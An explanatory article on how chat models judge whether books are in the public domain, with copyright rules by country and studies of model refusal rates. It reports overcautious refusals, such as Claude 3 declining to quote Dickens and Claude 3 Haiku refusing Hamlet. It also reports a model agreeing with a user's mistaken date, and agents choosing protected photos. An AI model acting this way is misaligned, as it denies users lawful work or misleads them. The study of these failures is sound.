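# How language models misjudge whether literary works are in the public domain

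## What a model has to work out before it quotes an old book

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a request. People ask them for poems, opening chapters, modernised scenes from old plays and sequels to old novels. Many of those works are in the public domain, which means that copyright does not protect them in a given country and anyone there may copy or adapt them. Others are still under copyright. The assistant has to tell the two apart, often without looking anything up, and it sometimes refuses to quote books that anyone may use or reproduces text that is still protected.

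In an exchange printed in *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's model Claude 3 needlessly refused to quote Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. A user asked for the first 1,000 words of the novel. Claude 3 replied that this would copy copyrighted material and offered a summary of the beginning instead. Dickens published the novel in 1859, and as Liu and colleagues note, it is not under copyright in any country.

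Another user, who posted a longer conversation with Claude 3 Opus, got a stranger answer about the same novel. The model acknowledged that the book was in the public domain but still declined to quote it, on the grounds that it should not reproduce substantial excerpts without permission. The user gave no new information about the novel and only asked whose permission that would be. Claude 3 Opus then answered that Dickens had died more than a century ago, that the copyright had expired and that its earlier reply had been too cautious, and it quoted the opening.

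### Copyright and how it ends

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, distribute and perform a work, and to make derivative works from it. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation, sequel or film, and its own copyright covers only what it adds. Tucker (2025) explains in *Lifecycle of Copyright*, a Library of Congress blog post, that copyright arises automatically once the author has fixed the work in a tangible form. Registration brings extra benefits but is optional, so there is no complete list of protected works for a model to have learned.

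The copyright term is the period for which a country's law protects a work. The first US federal copyright law, passed in 1790, set it at fourteen years, renewable for fourteen more, and later laws made it far longer. When the term ends, the work enters the public domain, and people may reproduce, perform, translate and adapt it without permission. Tucker adds that protections outside copyright law may still apply.

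Two rules settle most copyright questions about old books. The American publication-plus-95 rule protects many older published works until the end of the 95th year after publication. The life-plus-70 rule, which the EU, the UK and many other countries use, protects a work until the end of the 70th year after its author's death.

The U.S. Copyright Office, in its circular on the duration of copyright, derives the American term of 95 years from a first term of 28 years and a renewal term that Congress lengthened to 67 years in 1998. In the EU, the life-plus-70 rule rests on *Directive 2006/116/EC* (2006). US terms run to the end of the calendar year, as the writers' organisation Authors Alliance points out, so a whole year's books become free together on 1 January. The life-plus-70 rule works the same way. A book published in year *P* therefore becomes free on 1 January of *P* + 96 under the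 publication-plus-95 rule, and a book whose author died in year *D* becomes free on 1 January of *D* + 71 under the life-plus-70 rule.

In December 2026, every book published in the United States in 1930 or earlier is in the public domain there, including Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon* and the first four Nancy Drew mysteries. Books published in 1931 will join them on 1 January 2027. Copyright terms vary more between countries than these two rules suggest, but the rules are enough to show what a correct answer depends on.

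### The judgement in five steps

1. **Identify the exact text.** A title can stand for the author's original, a translation, an abridgement or a modern edition with notes, and each may have a copyright of its own.
2. **Recall the dates.** The publication-plus-95 rule needs the year in which the text first came out, and the life-plus-70 rule needs the year in which its author died.
3. **Choose the country.** Users rarely name one, and the work may be free in one place and protected in another.
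4. **Apply that country's rule at today's date.** This takes an addition and a comparison with the calendar.
5. **Decide what to do.** The model can quote, adapt, summarise or decline. Legal status does not settle this alone, since many countries let people quote short passages from protected works too.

A model does not have to go through these steps in order, or at all. But if it gets any of the points they cover wrong, its answer can be right only by luck.

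*A Tale of Two Cities* is about as easy as these cases get. The user asked for the start of the book and mentioned no translation or particular edition, so the text is Dickens's own English. He published it in 1859 and died in 1870. The user named no country, but the model doesn't need one, because the copyright would have expired by 1 January 1955 under the publication-plus-95 rule and by 1 January 1941 under the life-plus-70 rule. (The novel was in the public domain long before legislators wrote either rule, so these dates only show how far outside both terms it falls.) A model that thought today's date was fifty years earlier would reach the same result. Nobody holds the copyright in any country, so copyright gives the model no reason to withhold the passage.

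Whether a twentieth-century book is in the public domain often depends on the country. Agatha Christie published *The Murder at the Vicarage* in 1930 and died in 1976. As of December 2026, the novel is in the public domain in the United States but under copyright in the UK until the end of 2046. A model that doesn't account for the user's country can give a British and an American user the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. Liu and colleagues put 20 best-selling books with this kind of split status into a separate test set and did not define a correct response for them, because they considered it debatable whether a model should produce the text.

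A model can also get the public domain cutoff wrong in a way that is just as easy to miss. The 2024 edition of the U.S. Copyright Office circular puts works published in the United States before 1 January 1929 in the public domain. That was correct in 2024, but by December 2026 the cutoff has moved to 1 January 1931. A model that had learned the 1929 date but not how to calculate it would be two years out.

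Going through the steps also helps to locate a mistake. In the posted conversation, Claude 3 Opus declined to quote Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre*, saying the novel was still under copyright in most of the world. In the same reply, it correctly gave the publication year as 1847, so it had the date it needed but still stated a copyright status that the date rules out. It made the same mistake with *The Great Gatsby*, correctly dating the novel to 1925 but describing it as protected in most jurisdictions. The US copyright expired at the end of 2020. Under the life-plus-70 rule, protection expired at the end of 2010, because F. Scott Fitzgerald died in 1940.

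Claude 3 Opus then erred in the opposite direction. When the user remarked that Ernest Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms* had recently become free, the model agreed and supplied a passage. It correctly gave 1929 as the year of publication, but said the novel had entered the US public domain on 1 January 2020. The correct year is 2025 (1929 plus 96), so the model's date was five years too early, an error in the direction the user had suggested.

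### Two kinds of error and who pays for them

A false refusal means declining to quote or adapt a public-domain work on copyright grounds. A false clearance means treating a protected work as if it were in the public domain.

When a model wrongly refuses to quote or adapt a public-domain work, a teacher may go without a passage, or a theatre group without an adaptation. The loss is usually small for a famous novel, because the user can quickly find the text online. It is larger when the user believes the model's explanation and drops a lawful project, or looks for a licence that nobody can sell. Liu and colleagues also mention harm to research when a model blocks public-domain texts.

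When a model wrongly treats a work as being in the public domain, it mostly hurts people outside the conversation. The copyright holder loses control over the work and perhaps a fee. A user who publishes the result in good faith may face a legal claim, and so may the company behind the assistant. The company's legal risk gives developers a motive to prefer the opposite error, treating a public domain work as copyrighted.

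A model can avoid all false clearances by declining every request, or all false refusals by declining none. A low count of either error is therefore poor evidence of good judgement without the count of the other.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. In the process, the model learns facts about books and memorizes some passages word for word, mostly from texts that occur often in the collection. Then, in preference training, human raters or a model standing in for them score alternative answers, and the developers train the model towards the answers that score higher. If raters reward polite refusals of requests for song lyrics, the model may well start to refuse requests that merely resemble them.

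*CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark for copyright defences that uses five public-domain novels as stand-ins for protected books, warns that preference training would probably suppress factual answers along with copying unless developers fit the preference examples to the task. The researchers expected this effect but did not measure it, though it is consistent with a model that refuses to quote Dickens but still gives his birth and death dates.

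The company that offers the assistant then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps use this prompt to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. The published prompts do not apply to the API, which other developers use to build on the model, so a model used that way may have no date to calculate from unless the developer supplies one. Some companies also run an output filter, a separate program that stops or cuts an answer, for instance when it matches known text.

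### Refusing, misjudging and not remembering

Any of these layers can produce a refusal, so a refusal does not by itself show that the model got the legal status wrong. In the posted conversation about Dickens, for example, Claude 3 Opus correctly said the novel was in the public domain but wrongly declined to quote it in the same reply. With *Jane Eyre*, a few lines earlier, it had misjudged the legal status itself. A count of refusals alone would not distinguish these two errors.

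A written rule can have this effect on purpose. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page that carries the English prompt of 1 September 2026 under German headings, tells the model not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles. It makes an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but does not mention prose in that exception. It also tells the model to decline when it is unsure of a work's date. Read literally, the rule bars the model from quoting the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, even if it has every fact about the novel right. Only a test could show whether Fable 5.1 applies the rule this strictly.

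The instructions differ even within one company. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian page for a sister model, has no such rule in the refusals section of its 9 November 2026 prompt. The prompt does list an "ip_reminder" among the messages that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags a conversation. The name suggests intellectual property, but the prompt does not give the message's wording. The programmer Willison (2026) observes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that important parts of what the model receives remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot rule out further instructions.

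A model may also be unable to recite a novel's first page, even if it was trained on many texts about the novel. It may then decline, paraphrase or make something up. Liu and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small downloadable model, refused almost no requests for public-domain works but reproduced less of the originals than the other downloadable models in the test. They concluded that it had probably never memorised the texts. Similarly, a model that copies little from protected books may be avoiding copyright infringement or may not have memorised them.

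The reason a model gives for refusing to quote a book is weak evidence of why it refused. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a study that asked models to repeat text from Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's GPT models sometimes refused, citing the text's length and copyright policies. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles on certain conditions, so the researchers judged the copyright refusals overly cautious. They also doubted that length was the real reason, since the same models had complied with many longer requests. When a model cites copyright in refusing to quote a book, it may likewise be producing wording that training made likely, without having assessed that particular book.

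Liu and colleagues recorded a refusal when a reply matched a stock phrase such as "I apologize". This is a reasonable way to measure how often a model declines, but it doesn't show why. To separate the causes, a tester would have to ask about the book's copyright status in one conversation, naming a country and a date, and request the passage in another. The tester would also need to check that the model can produce the passage at all, perhaps by giving it the first few lines and letting it continue.

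## How often models refuse texts that anyone may use

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. Two research groups measured it in 2024 for both public-domain and protected works. Developers have since replaced the tested models, so the results are weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

### One hundred books and one hundred poems

Liu and colleagues collected 100 poems they classed as free of copyright and 100 books they classed as free of copyright "in most countries". They took the books from lists of best-sellers and popular nineteenth-century titles, and the poems from a website's list of the most famous poems in English. For comparison, they added 50 copyrighted books, the lyrics of 100 heavily streamed songs, and the 20 books with split status.

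Each model received two kinds of prompt. One was a direct request for the first 100 words of a book, identified by title and author, or for the whole of a poem. The other was the first 50 words of the text with no instruction, to see whether the model would continue it.

The stock phrases that counted as refusals included apologies, statements that the model can't answer or that a rule forbids answering, and offers to summarize the text. Replies that the company's safety filter blocked also counted.

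The table gives the refusal rates, averaged over the two kinds of prompt.

| Model | Public-domain poems | Public-domain books | Protected books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
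| Mistral 7B | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused public-domain books exactly as often as protected ones, so a refusal didn't indicate a book's copyright status. When the researchers asked directly, it refused all 50 protected books and all 100 public-domain books, including *Hamlet*, which Shakespeare wrote about a century before the first copyright statute. When they gave it only the opening words, it refused half of each set.

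GPT-4o's refusals seem to have depended on the user asking for a text by name. It refused 98% of direct requests for protected books but never declined to continue one when given only its opening words, which averages to 49%. Its average for public-domain books was 2.0%, so it refused at most 4% of direct requests for them. GPT-4o therefore separated the two groups well when users asked for books by name, and much better than the 49% average suggests.

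Gemini 1.5 Pro had an unusual result, refusing 17% of public-domain books and no protected ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model could not tell the two apart. Another possible explanation is that a filter blocked some of the replies. A filter that stops long recitations would mostly block classics, because those are the texts models have memorized best. The researchers did not report blocked replies separately, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

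Phrase matching can also miscount refusals. The list includes "I do not have the information", which may be an accurate reply from a model that never memorised the poem. A model could also decline in words not on the list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is simple pattern matching. A few misread replies would matter for a rate of 2%, or four replies out of 200, but they could hardly explain Claude 3 Haiku's results.

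Liu and colleagues also inserted a false notice before each request for a public-domain book, stating that the material was copyrighted and must not be copied, along with examples of suitable refusals. Llama 2 then refused 64% of the requests, Llama 3 refused 96% and Mistral 7B refused all of them. Without the notice, none of the three refused more than 4%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models cannot determine a text's status when the prompt states it wrongly. However, the prompt also included an instruction not to copy, which the models may have followed without assessing the book's status.

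### Books that are free in some countries only

Of the 20 books with split status, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused direct requests for 1 (5%), GPT-4o for 16 (80%), and Claude 3 Haiku for all 20. The other five models refused none.

Liu and colleagues read the jump from 5% to 80% as a sign that GPT-4o was more aware of copyright. It was certainly more cautious, but whether it was more accurate depends on the user's country, which the prompts did not mention.

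The publication dates allow a rough check for an American user in 2024. Eight of the twenty books were in the public domain in the United States by then, including E. M. Forster's *A Passage to India* and Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. The other twelve, such as John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, were still protected. GPT-4o refused sixteen, so at least four of its refusals concerned books that an American could copy freely. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only one, so it failed to refuse at least eleven books that were protected there. (Quoting 100 words from a protected novel may be lawful anyway, so these were not necessarily infringements.)

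Some of the labels also look out of date, because the appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper gives the US cutoff as 1 January 1924. The correct cutoff in 2024 was 1 January 1929.

This probably explains why Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* (1925) and *To the Lighthouse* (1927) are in the split-status set. Woolf died in 1941, so by 2024 both novels were free under both the publication-plus-95 and life-plus-70 rules. A few countries have longer terms, so the split-status label may be right somewhere. For most users, though, refusing either novel would have been a false refusal.

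At least one label is doubtful in the other direction. The public-domain set includes William Carlos Williams's "This Is Just To Say", which appeared in 1934. If the copyright holder renewed its US copyright, the poem is protected there until the end of 2029, and a model that declined to recite it in full was reasonable. One poem in a hundred barely affects the rates in the table. Still, people who study copyright compliance classified the poems by hand, with time to look things up, and they used an old cutoff just as a model might.

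### Measuring the text instead of the refusal

In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) mainly measured how much of a book a model reproduced. They chose 20 protected and 20 public-domain books, all very well known and written in English. Following the life-plus-70 rule, they counted a book as public domain if its author had died before 1954. They tested seven models that were current in January 2024.

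They asked for far more text than Liu and colleagues had, typically the full first chapter, the complete last chapter, or the longest quotation the model could produce. The researchers wanted to imitate people who need passages for an essay, and they requested as much text as possible so that being helpful would conflict with respecting copyright.

Mueller and colleagues counted a reproduced passage only if it was longer than 160 characters, roughly two or three lines of a printed page. They took this number from a German law on platforms where users upload content, which presumes under certain conditions that reusing up to 160 characters of a text is lawful. They treated anything longer as a presumed infringement if the book was protected. They note that European copyright law has no general minimum length, so the threshold is a practical choice for an experiment and not a rule about what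 a chatbot may quote.

The matching program allowed a single word in the reply to differ from the book, such as an American spelling in place of a British one, as long as the two words before it matched. This turned up 52.5% more matches than a search for identical text. The researchers checked the most doubtful matches by hand and found that all were real reproductions.

For each model, they added up the matching characters and divided by the number of books, separately for the two sets. From these averages they calculated the copyright discrimination ratio:

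copyright discrimination ratio = characters reproduced per protected book ÷ characters reproduced per public-domain book

A low ratio means that a model reproduces little protected text relative to public-domain text. GPT-4's ratio is 0.023 (774.5 ÷ 33,034.1), so it reproduced about 23 characters from protected books for every 1,000 from public-domain books. The ratio for the largest Llama 2 model is 0.367 (697.2 ÷ 1,898.7), or about 367 characters per 1,000.

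GPT-4 reproduced slightly more protected text than the other model, but its ratio is lower because it reproduced about 17 times as much public-domain text.

### Why a good ratio can hide false refusals

GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored 0.023 (61.5 ÷ 2,716.0). This was as good as GPT-4's score, but GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced only about a twelfth as much public-domain text.

The ratio misses this because it divides one amount of reproduced text by the other. If a model starts refusing nine in ten requests at random, regardless of copyright, it will on average reproduce a tenth as much protected text and a tenth as much public-domain text as before, so the ratio will stay the same. The ratio measures how selective a model is with the text it does reproduce. Measuring false refusals requires looking at the amount of public-domain text on its own.

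Older versions of the same models show that this problem occurs in practice. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratio improved from 0.114 to 0.023 between its June and November 2023 versions, but the public-domain text it reproduced fell by 89%, from 25,390 to 2,716 characters per book. GPT-4 improved from 0.143 to the same ratio over that period, while the public-domain text it reproduced rose from 23,199 to 33,034 characters per book.

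A model can also get a good ratio because it has memorised very little. Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built on Meta's first Llama, had the best ratio, 0.022. It reproduced only about 159 characters per public-domain book, and none of its labelled replies was a refusal. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it had memorised only very popular public-domain texts. If so, its low ratio reflects which texts it had memorised rather than any judgement about copyright.

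The researchers labelled at least 260 replies by hand for each model and each set of books to see what the models did instead of reproducing the text. They recorded refusals that mentioned copyright separately from those that gave another reason or none.

| Model | Public-domain books: refusals citing copyright | Public-domain books: all refusals | Protected books: all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
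| GPT-4 | 17.6% | 19.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8% | 91.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 10.3% | 11.5% | 44.1% |

Mueller and colleagues give the rate of mistaken refusals as a range, in which the lower figure counts only refusals that cited copyright and the upper figure counts all of them. The rate was 18–19% for GPT-4, 10–12% for Llama 2 and 35–91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The way refusals are counted matters a great deal for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because more than half of its replies about public-domain books were refusals that did not mention copyright. When asked for the last chapter of *The Hobbit*, which is protected, it wrote only that it couldn't do that and offered a summary. A similar refusal for a public-domain book could come from the same training as refusals that cite copyright, or it could be a response to the length of the request. Only the 35% of replies that cited copyright clearly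 fit the definition of a false refusal. Even by that count, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about twice as badly as GPT-4. When every refusal is counted, it refused requests for public-domain and protected books at almost the same rate.

These percentages cover both ordinary requests and requests that the researchers worded to get past a refusal. The published table does not separate the two, and the rates for ordinary requests alone might be somewhat different.

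Llama 2 had a low refusal rate for public-domain texts, but in 39.0% of its replies about those books, it presented invented text as if it came from the book, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. A fake opening to *Moby-Dick* is arguably worse for a user than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

Mueller and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book but still described the book as under copyright. They do not report how often this happened. Claude 3 Opus made the same mistake about *Jane Eyre*. Teaching such a model more publication dates may not prevent this mistake.

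GPT-4 was inconsistent with protected books too. In a smaller sample where each reply could have several labels, it said it would not provide a protected text but still reproduced more than 160 characters of it in about 3% of cases.

### Two very different rates for the same model

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3% of direct requests for public-domain books, while Mueller and colleagues put the refusal rate at 35% or more. Both groups used famous English-language classics, and some titles, such as *Frankenstein* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, were in both tests.

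The most obvious difference is the amount of text. A request for the whole last chapter of a novel looks more like copying the book than a request for its first 100 words, which could be for a quotation. If preference training had made the model more likely to refuse long passages, it would refuse the last chapter much more often, even if the book was in the public domain. The groups may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour drastically over five months in 2023 and could have done so again. The two studies don't firmly establish which explanation is right, and both may be.

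A model's false refusal rate means little without the model's version and the wording of the requests. A tester could lower the rate for almost any model by asking for less text.

### Agents that pick protected pictures

The most recent of these experiments, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), tested AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a file browser. The agents had to choose a photograph for a company's web page, for merchandise such as T-shirts, or for a presentation to investors.

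Each agent could choose from 200 photographs. Half were public domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and the rest were copyrighted ones from a commercial photo library. The researchers paired photographs of similar content and quality so that an agent had no reason to prefer the copyrighted ones. Every file had a copyright notice in its metadata, and the agents had a tool for reading the metadata.

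When the instructions did not mention copyright, the eleven models chose a protected picture in 37.9% to 50.4% of runs, depending on the model and the task. Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rate overall. Half of the pictures were protected, so the weakest models did no better than random choice.

When the instructions told the agents to respect copyright, the range fell to between 9.6% and 25.0%. So the models could find and understand the notices but often didn't look. The researchers also examined the records of 100 failed runs from three models. In about 45%, the agent never opened the metadata, and in about 10% it recognised the copyright problem but put the user's wishes first.

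In roughly another 25%, the agent read the notice but went wrong afterwards. Some agents understood that the picture was protected but reasoned that the user must already have the rights, because it was in the project folder. Others looked at so many files that they lost track of which ones were protected, which is a mistake about status rather than permission. The remaining failures were mixed, and in some the agent referred to files that didn't exist. Hui and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

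Another result suggests that the main problem was a failure to check. When prompts told the agent not to worry about licences, the four open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, chose more protected pictures than when nobody had mentioned copyright, but the seven proprietary models chose fewer. On the web-page task, for example, Claude 4.5 Opus's rate fell from 38.3% to 19.6%. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licences, even to dismiss them, may have made the proprietary models more careful.

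Without a reminder about copyright, people who did the same tasks chose protected pictures about 36% of the time, which was not much better than the models. When people were instructed to respect copyright, their rate fell to between 0% and 6.6%, lower than any model's. The models therefore had some trouble following the rule even when instructed to.

*Copyright-Bench* provides little evidence about how models judge the status of novels. Its agents could read a picture's copyright status in a file, while an assistant asked for a page of Woolf often has only its memory. The agents also had no reason to refuse, because a picture they could freely use was always available. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that models are generally cautious about copyright. Claude 3 Haiku refused every classic it was asked for, and two years later a much stronger Claude model picked protected photographs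 in over a third of runs. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, but models seem more cautious when asked to recite a named book than when asked to find a nice picture.

### Easy books and missing tests

The books in the two 2024 studies are a fairly easy test. The newest of Liu and colleagues' 100 public-domain books is Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence* (1920). In Mueller and colleagues' sets, the newest public-domain book is *The Great Gatsby* (1925) and the oldest protected one is *The Hobbit* (1937).

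None of the 40 books falls between those two dates, so a model could sort them all correctly by treating everything from before 1930 as free. It wouldn't need to know when an author died, which country the user is in or what year it is, and harder cases depend on those facts. GPT-4o's low rate of false refusals shows that it recognised famous old books as old, but not that it could have handled a novel from 1928, which became free in the United States only in January 2024. The split-status books would have been a better test if they had come with correct answers.

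Another limit is that both studies tested only famous works. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text for training models. It includes more than 130,000 digitised books published in the United States before 1929, and hardly any of them are as well known as *Dracula*. A model may not have learned the publication date of an obscure book, and it may then refuse as a precaution or invent a passage. Neither study tested this. Both also used only English texts, including English versions of one or two foreign classics, so their results don't show how models respond when a German reader asks for a German novel.

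A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that compared how current assistants respond to requests for public-domain books and for protected ones. *CopyShield* does not make this comparison. It used public-domain novels as stand-ins for protected ones, so declining to continue *Pride and Prejudice* was the correct response in its test.

The rate at which today's assistants wrongly refuse public-domain texts is therefore unknown. It could be lower than in 2024, since a model can refuse most protected books and still supply most public-domain ones, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o already did then. It could also be high for a particular product, because a company can add a rule such as the one in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt, which makes no exception for old prose. A new test would have to cover the apps people use as well as the underlying models.

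## How copyright terms differ by country

Liu and colleagues did not set a correct answer for their 20 books whose copyright status differs by country. Within a single country, a few dates usually determine a book's status. Status is hardest to work out in the United States, where the rules depend on when and where a book was published and, for some decades, on what the publisher did afterwards.

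### The US rules in December 2026

Hirtle (2019), in *Copyright Term and the Public Domain in the United States*, sets out the American rules in a long chart. It gives the position on 1 January 2019, so the boundaries that move every year have since moved by seven years. The chart and the statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright* reprints, lead to this procedure for December 2026:

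1. If nobody has ever published the text, count 70 years from the author's death. The text is free if the author died before 1956. If the author is anonymous, or nobody knows when they died, count 120 years from the year of writing.
2. If the text came out before 1931, it is free.
3. If it came out from 1931 to 1963, look in the first edition for a copyright notice, which gives the year and the owner's name. Without a notice, the text is free. With one, find out whether the owner renewed the copyright. If not, the text is free. If so, count 95 years from publication.
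4. If it came out from 1964 to 1977, look only for the notice. With one, count 95 years. The first of these books will become free on 1 January 2060.
5. If it came out in 1978 or later, assume that it is still under copyright. The term is usually the author's life plus 70 years. (Until March 1989, a publisher could still lose the copyright by leaving out the notice and not registering the work within five years.)
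6. If the text first came out abroad and step 3 or 4 makes it free, check whether Congress restored its copyright in the 1990s.

A model's memory is least useful for the renewal question in step 3. Copyright in those years initially lasted 28 years, and the owner had to apply for renewal before the 28th year ended, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 6A*. For a novel from 1940, the application had to be filed in 1967 or 1968. Two novels from the same year can therefore differ in status, and neither the text nor the authors' dates will show why. A model that counts 95 years for every book from this period will wrongly refuse requests for books whose owners never renewed. The problem ends with books from 1964, because Congress made their renewal automatic in 1992, according to an archived U.S. Copyright Office circular.

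Foreign books need the extra check because many fell into the US public domain when their publishers left out an American copyright notice or didn't apply for renewal, and Congress later restored copyright in many of them through the Uruguay Round Agreements Act (URAA) of 1994. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Restoration Under the URAA* lists the conditions. At least one author had to be a citizen or resident of an eligible foreign country when the work was created. The work had to be still under copyright in its home country on the date of restoration, 1 January 1996 for most countries. It had to have lost US copyright for a reason such as a missing notice or renewal, and it must not have been published in the United States within 30 days of its first publication abroad.

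A restored copyright lasts as long as it would have if the owner had never lost it. In the circular's example, a French short story first published without a copyright notice in 1935 stays under copyright in the United States until the end of 2030.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* doesn't meet the 30-day condition for restoration, because it came out in London on 8 June 1949 and in New York five days later. Its US status therefore depends on renewal. American printings carry a renewal notice from 1977, so its US copyright lasts 95 years from publication.

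Step 2 has an exception in nine western states, including California and Washington, where Hirtle's chart treats some foreign-language books as if they were unpublished. The exception covers those published in or after July 1909 without an American copyright notice and never republished with one. It comes from a 1996 appeals court decision about Felix Salten's *Bambi*. A German novel of this kind from 1925 whose author died in 1960 is in the public domain in New York but may be under copyright in California until the end of 2030.

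Hirtle also lists a few countries, including Iran and Ethiopia, that had no copyright relations with the United States in 2019. A novel written by an Iranian resident and published in Iran had no US copyright, however recent it was.

### Counting from the author's death

In most other countries, a work's copyright status depends on fewer facts. For an ordinary book by one known author, the year of the author's death is usually enough to determine it. The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2026?* says there is "no one single public domain" and groups many countries by how many years copyright lasts after the author's death. The table adds Canada and Mexico, which need more explanation.

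| Country or group | Term | Free in December 2026 if the author died in |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, most of Africa and Asia | Life plus 50 | 1975 or earlier |
| UK, Russia, most of the EU and South America | Life plus 70 | 1955 or earlier |
| Canada | Life plus 70, formerly 50 | 1971 or earlier |
| Mexico | Life plus 100 | 1925 or earlier, on a plain count |

On 30 December 2022, Canada extended its copyright term from 50 to 70 years after the author's death. The earlier term is in section 6 of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (2002), and the current one is in the same section of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (2022).

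When Parliament extended the copyright term, works already in the public domain stayed there. The University of Alberta's *Extension to Copyright Term in Canada* (2022) explains that works by authors who died in 1971 became free on 1 January 2022 and remained free. Works by authors who died in 1972 would have become free on 1 January 2023, two days after the new law took effect, but will now remain under copyright until 1 January 2043. The University of Lethbridge Library's *General term of copyright to change in December 2022* notes that no further works will enter the Canadian public domain before then.

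A model that applies only Canada's current copyright term, the author's life plus 70 years, will wrongly refuse requests for some public-domain books. C. S. Lewis died in 1963, so the Narnia books entered the public domain in Canada in 2014 under the old term of life plus 50 years. The current term would keep them under copyright until the end of 2033. A model that applies only the old term makes the opposite mistake with J. R. R. Tolkien, who died in 1973. It would put *The Hobbit* in the Canadian public domain from 2024, twenty years too early.

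Mexico's term of life plus 100 years is unusually long. The table simply counts 100 years from the author's death, which may overstate protection for older authors, because Mexico reached 100 years through several extensions and an extension does not necessarily revive an expired copyright. *Federal Law on Copyright* (2026), in the database of laws kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, records amendments up to 14 May 2026. Because the law keeps changing, it is best to check the current text before relying on the Mexican term.

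A foreign book can have a shorter copyright term than a local one. Under the rule of the shorter term, a country applies either its own term or that of the work's country of origin, usually the country of first publication, whichever ends first. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, makes this the default but lets each country decide otherwise. The EU directive on copyright terms requires the rule for works from outside the EU whose authors are not EU citizens, with some exceptions for older commitments.

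Dashiell Hammett died in 1961, so a life-plus-70 term would keep *The Maltese Falcon* under copyright until the end of 2031. But Hammett was American, and the novel's US copyright expired at the end of 2025. In EU countries that apply the rule of the shorter term, the novel therefore entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, six years earlier. Germany is an exception because an 1892 treaty with the United States gives American works the full German term. A model that only adds 70 years to the year of Hammett's death will get the right answer for Germany but the wrong one for most other EU countries.

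Article 7 of Mexico's *Ley Federal del Derecho de Autor* (Cámara de Diputados, 2020) gives foreign authors the same rights as Mexican authors, subject to the terms of the law and of Mexico's treaties. That wording alone does not establish whether an American novel gets the full hundred years of protection.

The United States does not shorten its copyright term to match a shorter term in a work's home country. Restoration under the URAA depended partly on whether the work was still under copyright in its home country, but only on the date of restoration. If the copyright later expires there, the restored American copyright continues.

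### Which rule is stricter?

American copyright is not always longer than copyright elsewhere, and a book in the public domain in the United States may still be protected in other countries, though people sometimes assume otherwise. The table gives the first year in which each work is in the public domain, always from 1 January. All three authors were British by the time they died, and the rule of the shorter term does not reduce any of the British terms below.

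| Work | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Waste Land" (1922; T. S. Eliot died 1965) | 1998 (1922 + 76) | 2036 (1965 + 71) | 2016 (1965 + 51) |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949; George Orwell died 1950) | 2045 (1949 + 96) | 2021 (1950 + 71) | 2001 (1950 + 51) |
| *The Murder at the Vicarage* (1930; Agatha Christie died 1976) | 2026 (1930 + 96) | 2047 (1976 + 71) | 2047 (1976 + 71) |

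In December 2026, Americans may copy Eliot's poem and Christie's novel but not Orwell's novel. Of the three works, only Orwell's may be freely copied in the UK. Canadians may copy Eliot and Orwell but not Christie, whose books would have become free in Canada on 1 January 2027 if the term had stayed at 50 years after the author's death. New Zealand still uses that term, so her books will become free there on that date unless the law changes first.

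Which of the two main copyright terms ends first depends on how long the author lived after publication. A book becomes free in year *P* + 96 under the publication-plus-95 rule and in year *D* + 71 under the life-plus-70 rule, so the two years are the same when the author died 25 years after publication. If the author died sooner than that, as Orwell did, the life-plus-70 rule frees the book first; otherwise the publication-plus-95 rule does. Christie lived for 46 years after her novel was published, so it became free in the United States 21 years before it will in the UK. An author's late books therefore tend to be free sooner in the UK, while the early books of someone who lived to old age tend to be free sooner in the United States.

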